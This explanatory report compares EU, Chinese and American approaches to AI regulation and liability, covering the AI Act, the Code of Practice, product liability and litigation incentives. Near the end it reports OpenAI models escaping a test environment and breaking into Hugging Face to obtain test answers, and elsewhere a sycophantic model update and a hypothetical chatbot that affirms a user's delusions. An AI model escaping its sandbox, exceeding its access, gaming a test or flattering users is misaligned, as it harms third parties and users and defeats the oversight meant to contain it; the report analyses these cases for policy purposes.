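The newest ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Developers break it if they design a system for that purpose. They also break it if users can easily and predictably make such images and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A deployer breaks it only by using the system to make them. European lawmakers have therefore decided in advance when a developer is responsible for its users' misuse for one kind of harm, while American courts are still arguing about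 that question.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. Some are products, or safety parts of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Others are for listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The Commission can add uses within those areas, but adding a ninth would take new legislation.

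| | What the developer owes | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited uses** | Not to sell the system | Not to use it |
| **High-risk systems** | Manage risks, test, document, certify and monitor the system | Follow the instructions, assign trained overseers, keep logs and tell the people affected |
| **Chatbots and generated media** | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content so that software can detect it | Label deepfakes |
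| **General-purpose models** | Document the model, inform businesses that build on it and publish a summary of the training data | Nothing, unless its use falls into another row |

The Act imposes almost no duties on most other AI, such as spam filters. The rules for the pharmacy chatbot that missed a drug interaction depend on its category. If EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside check, the full high-risk rules apply. If it counts as ordinary customer service, the Act may require little more than telling customers they are talking to a machine.

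### A hiring tool from design to use

Suppose a software company builds a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules already set out what each company will have to do, but lawmakers have postponed them until late 2027 at the earliest.

The software company first decides whether its tool is high-risk. Employment is on the list of high-risk uses, but a developer can exempt a tool that poses no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs into a standard format. The developer must record its reasons and register the tool, but no official has to approve the decision. The ranking tool does not qualify for this exemption because it profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate them.

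Next, as part of risk management, the company has to look for ways the tool could harm people's health, safety or rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse. It might find that the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which penalises women who took time off to raise children. It would then have to redesign the tool, or add safeguards and warnings, until the remaining risk was "acceptable".

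The company must also test the tool against targets it set beforehand. For example, it might require the tool to recommend equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other, though the Act does not specify that margin.

The training data must suit the people the tool will assess. If the company trained it on the CVs of Dutch office workers, the company might need more data before selling the tool to a Spanish supermarket. The company may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, if it cannot find and correct bias any other way, but it must delete that information once it has corrected the bias.

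All this goes into a technical file, which the company must keep for ten years and show to officials on request. The tool must automatically record its operation. The supermarket also receives instructions that state how accurate the tool is, what could go wrong and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

The company then certifies itself without an outside body. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies its own quality management system, compares the technical file with the law's requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the file. The company signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. Outside assessors do examine some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already required outside assessment.

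Responsibility for human oversight is split between the two companies. The software company has to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The supermarket has to assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. But the software company largely decides how much oversight the tool needs, and the supermarket follows its manual.

Kaminski and Selbst suspect that this handover will sometimes fail. A recruiter with 400 applications to review in one afternoon may accept every ranking the tool produces, even though it has an override button and she has attended the training. Each company could then show that it complied with the Act, but nobody would be responsible for how the recruiter and the tool worked together.

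According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must also monitor how the tool performs, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Unlike the supermarket, a public hospital would have to assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

After the sale, the software company must keep collecting information about how the tool performs. If it has reason to think the tool breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw or disable the tool. If the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, the company must also investigate and inform the authorities. A supermarket that notices such a danger must stop using the tool and report the danger.

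### When a customer becomes the developer

A company that changes an AI system can take on all the developer's duties. *Article 25*, on the European Commission's website, gives three ways in which this happens, and the supermarket could do any of them:

- It puts its own name on the ranking tool.
- It makes a substantial modification, for example by retraining the tool on its own promotion records in a way that the software company had not planned for and that affects whether the tool meets the requirements.
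- It takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. If a manager pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the supermarket may have become the developer of a high-risk hiring system. It would then be responsible for the risk management, technical file and self-certification described above.

The original developer no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, but it must help the new provider by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so chatbot developers have a reason to put that statement in their terms. If they do, the supermarket would have the duties without the information it needs to carry them out, which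 is the opposite of what Shavell recommends.

Another rule partly fills this gap by requiring a company that makes a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the developer of the underlying model, on the information and access it needs. A supermarket chain may get good terms from a small software company, but it has much less bargaining power with OpenAI or Google.

Systems that keep learning after the sale do not need a new assessment each time they change, provided that the developer planned and documented the changes at the start. It is less clear when an unplanned update becomes a substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was preparing guidelines on this and on how to divide responsibility among the companies involved.

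Under the usual test, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Very few businesses come close to the threshold, so the original developer nearly always remains responsible for the model. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less of it.

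### The most capable models

The original 2021 bill classified AI by purpose, which did not suit models that can write poems, rank CVs and find security holes. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must give technical documents to officials on request, explain the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They do not need a CE mark or a conformity assessment. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

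Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kaminski and Selbst cite a 2025 count of about 20 such models. The developer must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply if the model is open source.

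The Act does not explain in detail how to do any of this, so the AI Office brought in independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. The Commission approved it in August 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, but those that refuse have to prove it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

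Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework that explains how it will judge and control systemic risks. The developer must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and releases it only if the remaining risk is within that limit. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model.

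Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company does this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that each developer must define and assign. A typical company might divide them like this:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk oversight** | Supervising how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board |
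| **Risk ownership** | Managing the risks from a model and responding to incidents | The head of research or product |
| **Risk support and monitoring** | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | A chief risk officer |
| **Risk assurance** | Giving the board an independent opinion on whether the process works | Internal or external auditors |

Suppose tests three days before a launch suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The head of product is responsible for dealing with the risk, but she also wants to launch on time. The chief risk officer can challenge her judgment because his job does not depend on the launch. Auditors can tell the board whether the tests were any good, and the board committee can ask why the company ran the tests so late.

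The Code also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. Banks and other industries with serious hazards already divide responsibility in similar ways. The arrangement makes it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague is handling the problem. However, it assigns tasks rather than personal liability, so if the head of product ignores the warning, the Commission can fine the company but not her.

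### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models instead of leaving them to 27 national authorities. It also supervises an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the model inside it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce a risk. Before making such a demand binding, officials may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the company. This leaves room for the kind of negotiation British pollution inspectors preferred.

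The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101*, on the Commission's website. The maximum is €15 million for any company with revenue below €500 million, and €1.2 billion for a company with revenue of €40 billion. The Digital Services Act, which the Commission is using against Meta, allows fines of up to 6%.

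The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules deliberately or carelessly, for giving misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it a chance to respond. The developer can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Staffing is a weaker point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic.

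Thirty-six specialists may be enough to read the reports from the few companies that train the most capable models, but they would struggle to repeat many of the tests, especially when developers release new models every few weeks. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This helps only if it can find experts who know the models well and do not depend on the developers for work.

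### A complaint but no compensation

If the supermarket's tool rejects a well-qualified applicant because she spent four years caring for her children, she can ask the supermarket to explain the tool's role in the decision. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that she does not need to show that the tool affected her personally.

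The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. It might investigate, order the software company to correct the tool and impose a fine, but none of this would get her the job or any money. The Act contains no right to sue for damages. It also gives her less control over her complaint than European data protection law would, which lets people take the regulator to court if they are dissatisfied with how it handled their complaint.

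Lawmakers left compensation to other laws. *Recital 170*, on the European Commission's website, states that European and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI. The applicant might sue the supermarket for sex discrimination, and someone with a physical injury might rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

This division disadvantages regulators as well as victims. The rejected applicant has little reason to spend weeks proving that the tool was biased if she can only send her findings to an official, whereas an American claimant could hope for damages.

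### Can companies check themselves?

The most common criticism of the Act is that it relies too much on the companies it regulates. Smuha (2025) argues in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI developers without adequate oversight or remedies. The EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment of high-risk systems but did not get it. Kaminski and Selbst are surprised that developers can certify their own AI even for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. They also worry that a company might add a human reviewer mainly to qualify for the opt-out, even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

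AI developers, like other manufacturers, know their own designs best, which is the traditional argument for self-assessment. But a firm that expects neither a lawsuit nor an inspection can still do too little to make its product safe.

Defenders of self-assessment also point out that a company that gives officials false or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its revenue. They add that outside assessors may be scarce, and that waiting for one could delay useful products. If self-assessment works badly, *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission require outside assessment without a new law.

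These answers are more convincing for a toy than for a hiring tool, because a parent can see that a toy has broken and report it, while a rejected applicant usually cannot see how the tool ranked anyone else. Inspectors may therefore never have a reason to open the tool's technical file.

A related criticism is that private organisations help define the Act's vague terms. The Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn phrases such as an "appropriate level of accuracy" into technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, officials must presume that the company complies with the matching part of the Act. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" around these softer standards.

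Large technology companies can afford to send engineers to years of committee meetings, while groups that represent job applicants usually cannot. In the hiring example, a standards committee could end up deciding how big a gap between men and women is tolerable, which is a political question that engineers have no special authority to answer.

Precise standards remove much of the guesswork that distorts firms' spending on safety in the model by Kolstad and colleagues. Authorities can also challenge a standard that proves inadequate, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the private bodies fail to deliver. It would probably be best for engineers to choose the measurement methods and for officials or legislators to decide which results are acceptable.

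Enforcement of the high-risk rules may be limited and uneven. In The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Nicoletta Rangone notes that Italy, Spain and Ireland chose authorities under government influence, while Lithuania, Latvia and others chose independent ones. Some authorities specialise in telecommunications and others in data or consumer protection, so they could interpret the same rule differently. The Act's defenders can reply that companies will do most of the compliance work themselves and that inspectors can concentrate on suspicious cases, but inspectors would need some way to identify those cases.

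Businesses more often complain that the Act is too strict. Rangone reports fears that its complexity will discourage experiments and leave Europe using AI made elsewhere. The cost of preparing a technical file could deter a small company from building a hiring tool, although the Act lets smaller firms use a simplified form. But most AI systems face few duties or none, and Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act is much less precautionary than Americans tend to assume.

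### China's filing system

Chinese officials check many AI models before the public can use them. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must carry out a security assessment and file details of the service with the regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot.

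The company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the documents and test the model with their own questions before passing the application to Beijing. Although the procedure is called a filing, it works much like a licence, because the company can't launch the model until the regulator accepts the filing.

China's tests are more specific than anything in the AI Act. Under technical requirements that a national standards committee published in 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Most of the risks concern what the model writes, from discrimination to subversion of the state, so a model could pass and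 still be good at breaking into computers.

Chinese rules also assign responsibility more simply. The company that offers the service to the public is responsible for what the model writes, as if the company had produced the content itself. If the model generates something illegal, the company must stop generating it, remove the content, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. A business that builds an app on a model already on file completes a lighter registration with the local office and must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had accepted 302 services and local offices had registered 105 apps.

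Private parties can also sue. In 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The judges found the company careless partly because it had not set up the complaints procedure and warnings that the *Interim Measures* required. American courts use safety rules as evidence of negligence in much the same way.

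China differs most from Europe in who can overrule the regulator. The EU's Court of Justice is independent of the Commission and can cancel its fines. In China, a company can sue an agency over a particular decision, but courts cannot strike down national regulations, and judges answer to the Communist Party. A developer also has good reason not to sue, because it will need the regulator's approval for its next service.

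On Kagan's grid, the AI Act is mostly bureaucratic legalism, because written rules bind both companies and officials. China's system also has detailed rules, but it is closer to political judgment, because officials have wide discretion over which models to accept. This discretion gives Chinese officials more power than the AI Office has to stop a dangerous model before its release. It also lets them block a harmless model for political reasons, with little risk that a judge will reverse the decision.

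## Can people harmed by AI sue in Europe?

People injured by AI can already sue in Europe, and a new law will soon make it easier for them to win. The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, mainly the revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for harm from defective products. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

Europe has had strict product liability since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

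### Which companies and products the directive covers

An injured person can sue the manufacturer of the product, the manufacturer of a faulty component, or a company that put its own name on the product. For example, if the pharmacy's chatbot carried the chain's brand, the customer who took ibuprofen with warfarin could probably sue both the chain and the developer of the model. Each would owe her the full amount, so she could still recover everything if one of them went bankrupt.

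If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A shop that merely sold the product has to pay only if it cannot name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product takes on the manufacturer's liability.

The directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a small model online is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds that model into a commercial app is liable for the model's defects. The exemption is less clear for a large company that gives away its own model, because a free product can still be commercial.

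The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification after that date may bring them under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Developers replace their models so often that most AI in use will probably come under the new rules soon.

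### Only some countries are ready

By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws, according to a count by the law firm Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), so at least four countries are ready. Austria had published a draft, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

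These delays matter because a directive does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. In a country that has missed the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot apply the directive itself against a developer. The injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state instead.

### Updates extend the manufacturer's responsibility

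A kettle manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the kettle was probably safe when it left the factory. A software company usually cannot use this defence, because the directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The company is liable if it releases an update that makes the product dangerous or fails to supply one needed to keep it safe.

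In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. Under the new rules, if a similar update injured someone, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that the model had been safe at launch. A developer that publishes its model's weights, however, could argue that it lost control of the model on the day of release.

### What the claimant has to prove

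The claimant must prove her damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including the predictable mistakes of children, and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so disclaimers like those that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim would be a weaker defence.

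If the claimant shows the court that her claim is plausible, the judge can order the company to disclose relevant documents and organise them so that she can understand them. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can keep trade secrets confidential.

The judge must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it has a duty to disclose.
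- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

The rule on malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts. The rule on safety requirements should let claimants rely on breaches of the AI Act, though the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

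Once the claimant has established a defect, the judge also presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes such damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the judge then presumes it. To qualify for this presumption, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

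### The company's defences

The most important defence for AI developers covers development risks. A company avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence weakens over time because courts consider what experts knew throughout the period in which the company controlled the product. Once researchers have documented a failure, a developer that keeps running the same model can no longer claim that the failure was undiscoverable.

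Countries may restrict or exclude this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The same AI failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

A company can also defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service, or that complying with the law caused the defect. It cannot limit its liability through its terms of use. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the company is still liable for the full amount, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce what the company owes.

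Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
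|---|---|
| **Death or physical injury** | Yes |
| **Psychological injury** | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| **Damaged property** | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| **Destroyed or corrupted data** | Yes, unless the owner used the data for work |
| **Pain and suffering** | Only if national law compensates it |
| **Money lost without an injury or damage** | No |
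| **Discrimination or loss of privacy** | No |

The applicant whom the supermarket's hiring tool rejected therefore cannot use the directive, even if she proves the tool was biased. The directive does not affect her other legal rights.

### A chatbot and a psychiatric injury

Suppose a student in Munich starts using a new chatbot in January 2027. She comes to believe that her neighbours are sending her coded messages, and for three months the chatbot agrees and helps her decode them. She stops sleeping and spends six weeks in hospital with psychosis.

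Suppose a woman in Europe suffers psychological harm from using an American developer's chatbot. Her injury qualifies for compensation because a psychiatrist has diagnosed it, whereas fear or distress without a diagnosis would not. She can sue the developer and its European representative. She shows the court her chat log and medical records, and the judge orders the developer to disclose how it tested the model on users with delusions.

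The developer's best reply may be that its chatbot's output is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

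The student would answer that she is complaining about how the software behaves, including its tendency to agree with users and its failure to notice a crisis. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia* between an app's design and the ideas it expresses. The student has the better argument, because a newspaper prints the same column for everyone, while the chatbot generated its replies in response to her symptoms. But no European court has settled this question under the new law.

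Proving causation would be the next difficulty, because there may be too few similar cases for a judge to find that such a defect typically causes psychosis. The student could argue that causation is excessively difficult to prove and that the chatbot was a likely cause. The developer might point to a family history of psychosis or to drug use. It would struggle to use the development-risk defence, because American families have been suing over similar harms since 2024.

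If a patient harmed by an AI system sues its developer and wins, German law lets her recover lost earnings and compensation for pain and suffering. Her health insurer can take over her claim for the hospital costs it paid and bring its own suit against the developer. European lawsuits over AI may therefore often involve an insurer with experienced lawyers rather than a patient acting alone.

### An agent that loses money

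Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon asks an AI agent to book a holiday villa and gives it her bank login. The agent pays €8,000 to a fraudulent website. She cannot claim compensation under the new directive because she has lost only money. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost funds. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

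The teacher could sue the company that sold her the agent, either for breach of contract or for carelessness. French law compensates purely financial losses from carelessness more readily than German law does. She could also ask her bank for a refund. EU law generally makes banks refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but the bank would answer that she authorised the agent.

If the agent had instead deleted the only copies of her family photographs, the directive would cover the cost of recovering them, unless she had also used them in a small business. The directive's exclusion of financial losses is a serious gap in its coverage of harm by agents, because people mainly use agents to book, buy and pay for things.

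### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law compensates. It would have kept the usual requirement to prove fault but made two parts of the case easier.

A court could have ordered the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If the claimant proved a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output, if this was reasonably likely. For AI that was not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the judge thought the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

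In the rejected job applicant's case, this would have let a judge order the supermarket and the software company to hand over the tool's test results. If the results showed that the software company had ignored the AI Act's rules on training data, the judge could have presumed that this failure produced her low ranking. She would still have had to prove that the ranking cost her the job. European discrimination law already makes the employer disprove bias once an applicant has facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to get without disclosure.

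The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. In a parliamentary debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said people would call an exploding phone charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers AI testing and development.

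The centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. But in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk named Axel Voss, a German member also from the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new Product Liability Directive will already treat AI that injures a consumer much like a faulty charger. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. As a company, Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI under the new directive, and a developer can also argue that a model it was still testing had not been put on the market. Kokalari does not address this problem in reply, since the AI Act can lead to fines but not to compensation.

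However, bringing back the 2022 proposal would solve only part of the problem, because claimants would still have to prove fault. The teacher in Lyon might find it hard to say what the agent's developer should have done differently. A law that dealt with agents properly would have to decide who pays for purely financial losses.

### Why Europeans may still sue less

Strict liability alone has not made Europeans sue as often as Americans. Western Europe already had strict liability in the 1990s, when the chemical company in Kagan and Axelrad's book faced far fewer product liability claims there than in the United States. Some of that gap may be due to where the company sold its products, but procedure and money also discourage European claims.

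Foster's *Legalism without adversarialism?* lists the obstacles to suing in most European countries: limited discovery, narrow rules on who may sue, a requirement that the loser pay the winner's costs, and bans on contingency fees and punitive damages. Public health care and benefits also reduce the need to sue.

Suppose the Munich student's claim is worth €30,000, she has a 30% chance of winning, and each side spends €8,000 on lawyers. If she wins, the developer pays her costs and she keeps the full €30,000. If she loses, she pays both sides' costs, which total €16,000. Her expected gain is therefore €9,000 and her expected loss is €11,200, so suing would cost her €2,200 on average unless she has legal expenses insurance, as many Germans do.

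The size of awards matters as much as who pays the lawyers. An American lawyer working for a third of the award would also turn down a $30,000 claim at those odds, because the expected fee is $3,000. But if an American jury might award $300,000 for the same injury, the expected fee rises to $30,000 and the case becomes worth taking.

The new directive's biggest change is to the rules on evidence. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond what Belgian courts can currently order. European disclosure will still be narrower than American discovery, because the claimant must first show that her claim is plausible and cannot search broadly through the company's files. Draft national laws also differ. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's would let judges make a company compile new documents, while Finland's would not let them enforce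 disclosure with fines.

Collective actions could make small claims worthwhile. A 2020 directive requires every EU country to let approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue for compensation on behalf of many people. Countries can require each victim to sign up, which usually means far fewer take part than in an American class action. The Netherlands lets foundations sue for all Dutch victims who do not opt out, so it is a likely place for a large European case against an AI developer.

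### Is Europe becoming more litigious?

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen would see the new directive as part of a wider move towards "Eurolegalism". He argues that opening national markets to competition replaced informal national regulation with detailed EU rules. The EU also divides power among many institutions and has few officials to enforce those rules, so its legislators give individuals and companies rights they can enforce in court. Kagan explains American litigation in much the same way.

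Francesca Bignami's research on data privacy found that agencies became tougher but still cooperated with companies, and that private litigation did not become the main means of enforcement.

Foster tested Kelemen's theory on competition and securities law, where he thought adversarial legalism was most likely to develop. He found that public authorities still do most of the enforcement. Private lawsuits are increasing, but most of the growth comes from "follow-on" claims that rely on a regulator's findings. For example, the Commission fined several truck manufacturers in 2016 for a price-fixing cartel, and hauliers across Europe then sued for compensation.

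Foster attributes this partly to politics. National governments can amend or block most EU laws, and they do not want private lawsuits to disrupt their own courts and agencies. Businesses also oppose such lawsuits, and both groups cite American litigation as a warning.

Some evidence supports Kelemen's view. *From Legislative Micromanagement to Litigation Evergreens* (Hermansen, 2026) examined all original EU directives and regulations from 1990 to 2020. Only a minority explicitly invited private enforcement, but that minority produced a disproportionate and growing share of the questions that national courts referred to the EU's Court of Justice. People evidently do sue when legislators give them the right to. But referred questions are an imperfect measure of litigation, because most lawsuits never produce one and many that do are against governments.

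EU legislators have recently become less willing to create new rights to sue. In 2026, they removed a duty on member states to let victims sue companies that fail to check their supply chains for human rights abuses (Rühl, 2026, *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*). That change and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive are evidence against a steady move towards litigation. The main exception is the new Product Liability Directive, which updates a right that Europeans have had since 1985.

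The evidence therefore favours Bignami on who enforces the law and Kelemen on how detailed the rules have become. It gives less support to Bignami's finding of cooperation, because Foster describes enforcement as formal and hierarchical, which is close to Kagan's bureaucratic legalism.

AI claims will probably follow the same pattern as the truck cases. A court will presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule, and the cheapest way to show this is to wait for a regulator to find the violation. The number of successful lawsuits may then depend on how many AI products European regulators have the staff to investigate.

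## Which system brings AI failures to light?

Courts and regulators can act only on failures they know about, and the developer usually knows first. A family suing over a chatbot may have a copy of the conversation, but only the company has its test results, staff warnings and records of similar failures.

American claimants get developers' files through discovery, while regulators use official powers to demand them. Neither method can produce records of tests that nobody ran, so exposing failures also depends on whether the law encourages developers to look for problems.

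### Discovery and official demands

A lawyer on a contingency fee has a strong reason to read thousands of emails looking for one that would shock a jury. Officials may give up sooner. In 2007, American car safety officials decided not to investigate airbag failures in some General Motors cars. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in one of the company's cars in 2010. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer discovered that General Motors had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. The company settled confidentially in September 2013 and began recalling cars five months later. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

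Ramakrishnan cites research on other car recalls in which private lawyers played a similar investigative role. But discovery happens only if somebody sues, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes the evidence public. When Character.AI settled *Garcia*, the public lost the chance to hear in court how the company had tested its chatbots.

Officials can investigate before anyone is hurt. The AI Office can question a developer, and an American attorney general can issue a subpoena, a binding demand for information, before deciding whether to sue. The AI Office can also test a model itself, whereas discovery mostly reaches evidence that already exists. However, officials have to know what to ask for, and they often keep the answers confidential.

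| Method | What has to happen first | Who sees the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | Somebody sues | The other side, and the public if the evidence comes out in court | A settlement ends it |
| **State subpoena** | An attorney general opens an investigation | The attorney general, and the public if a lawsuit follows | The company may answer narrowly |
| **AI Office request** | Officials decide to ask | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | A small staff has to ask the right questions |
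| **Mandatory incident report** | An event meets the legal definition | Usually only officials | The definition may be too narrow |

### The summer 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been measuring how well two models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and put the models in a test environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

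About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the California lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

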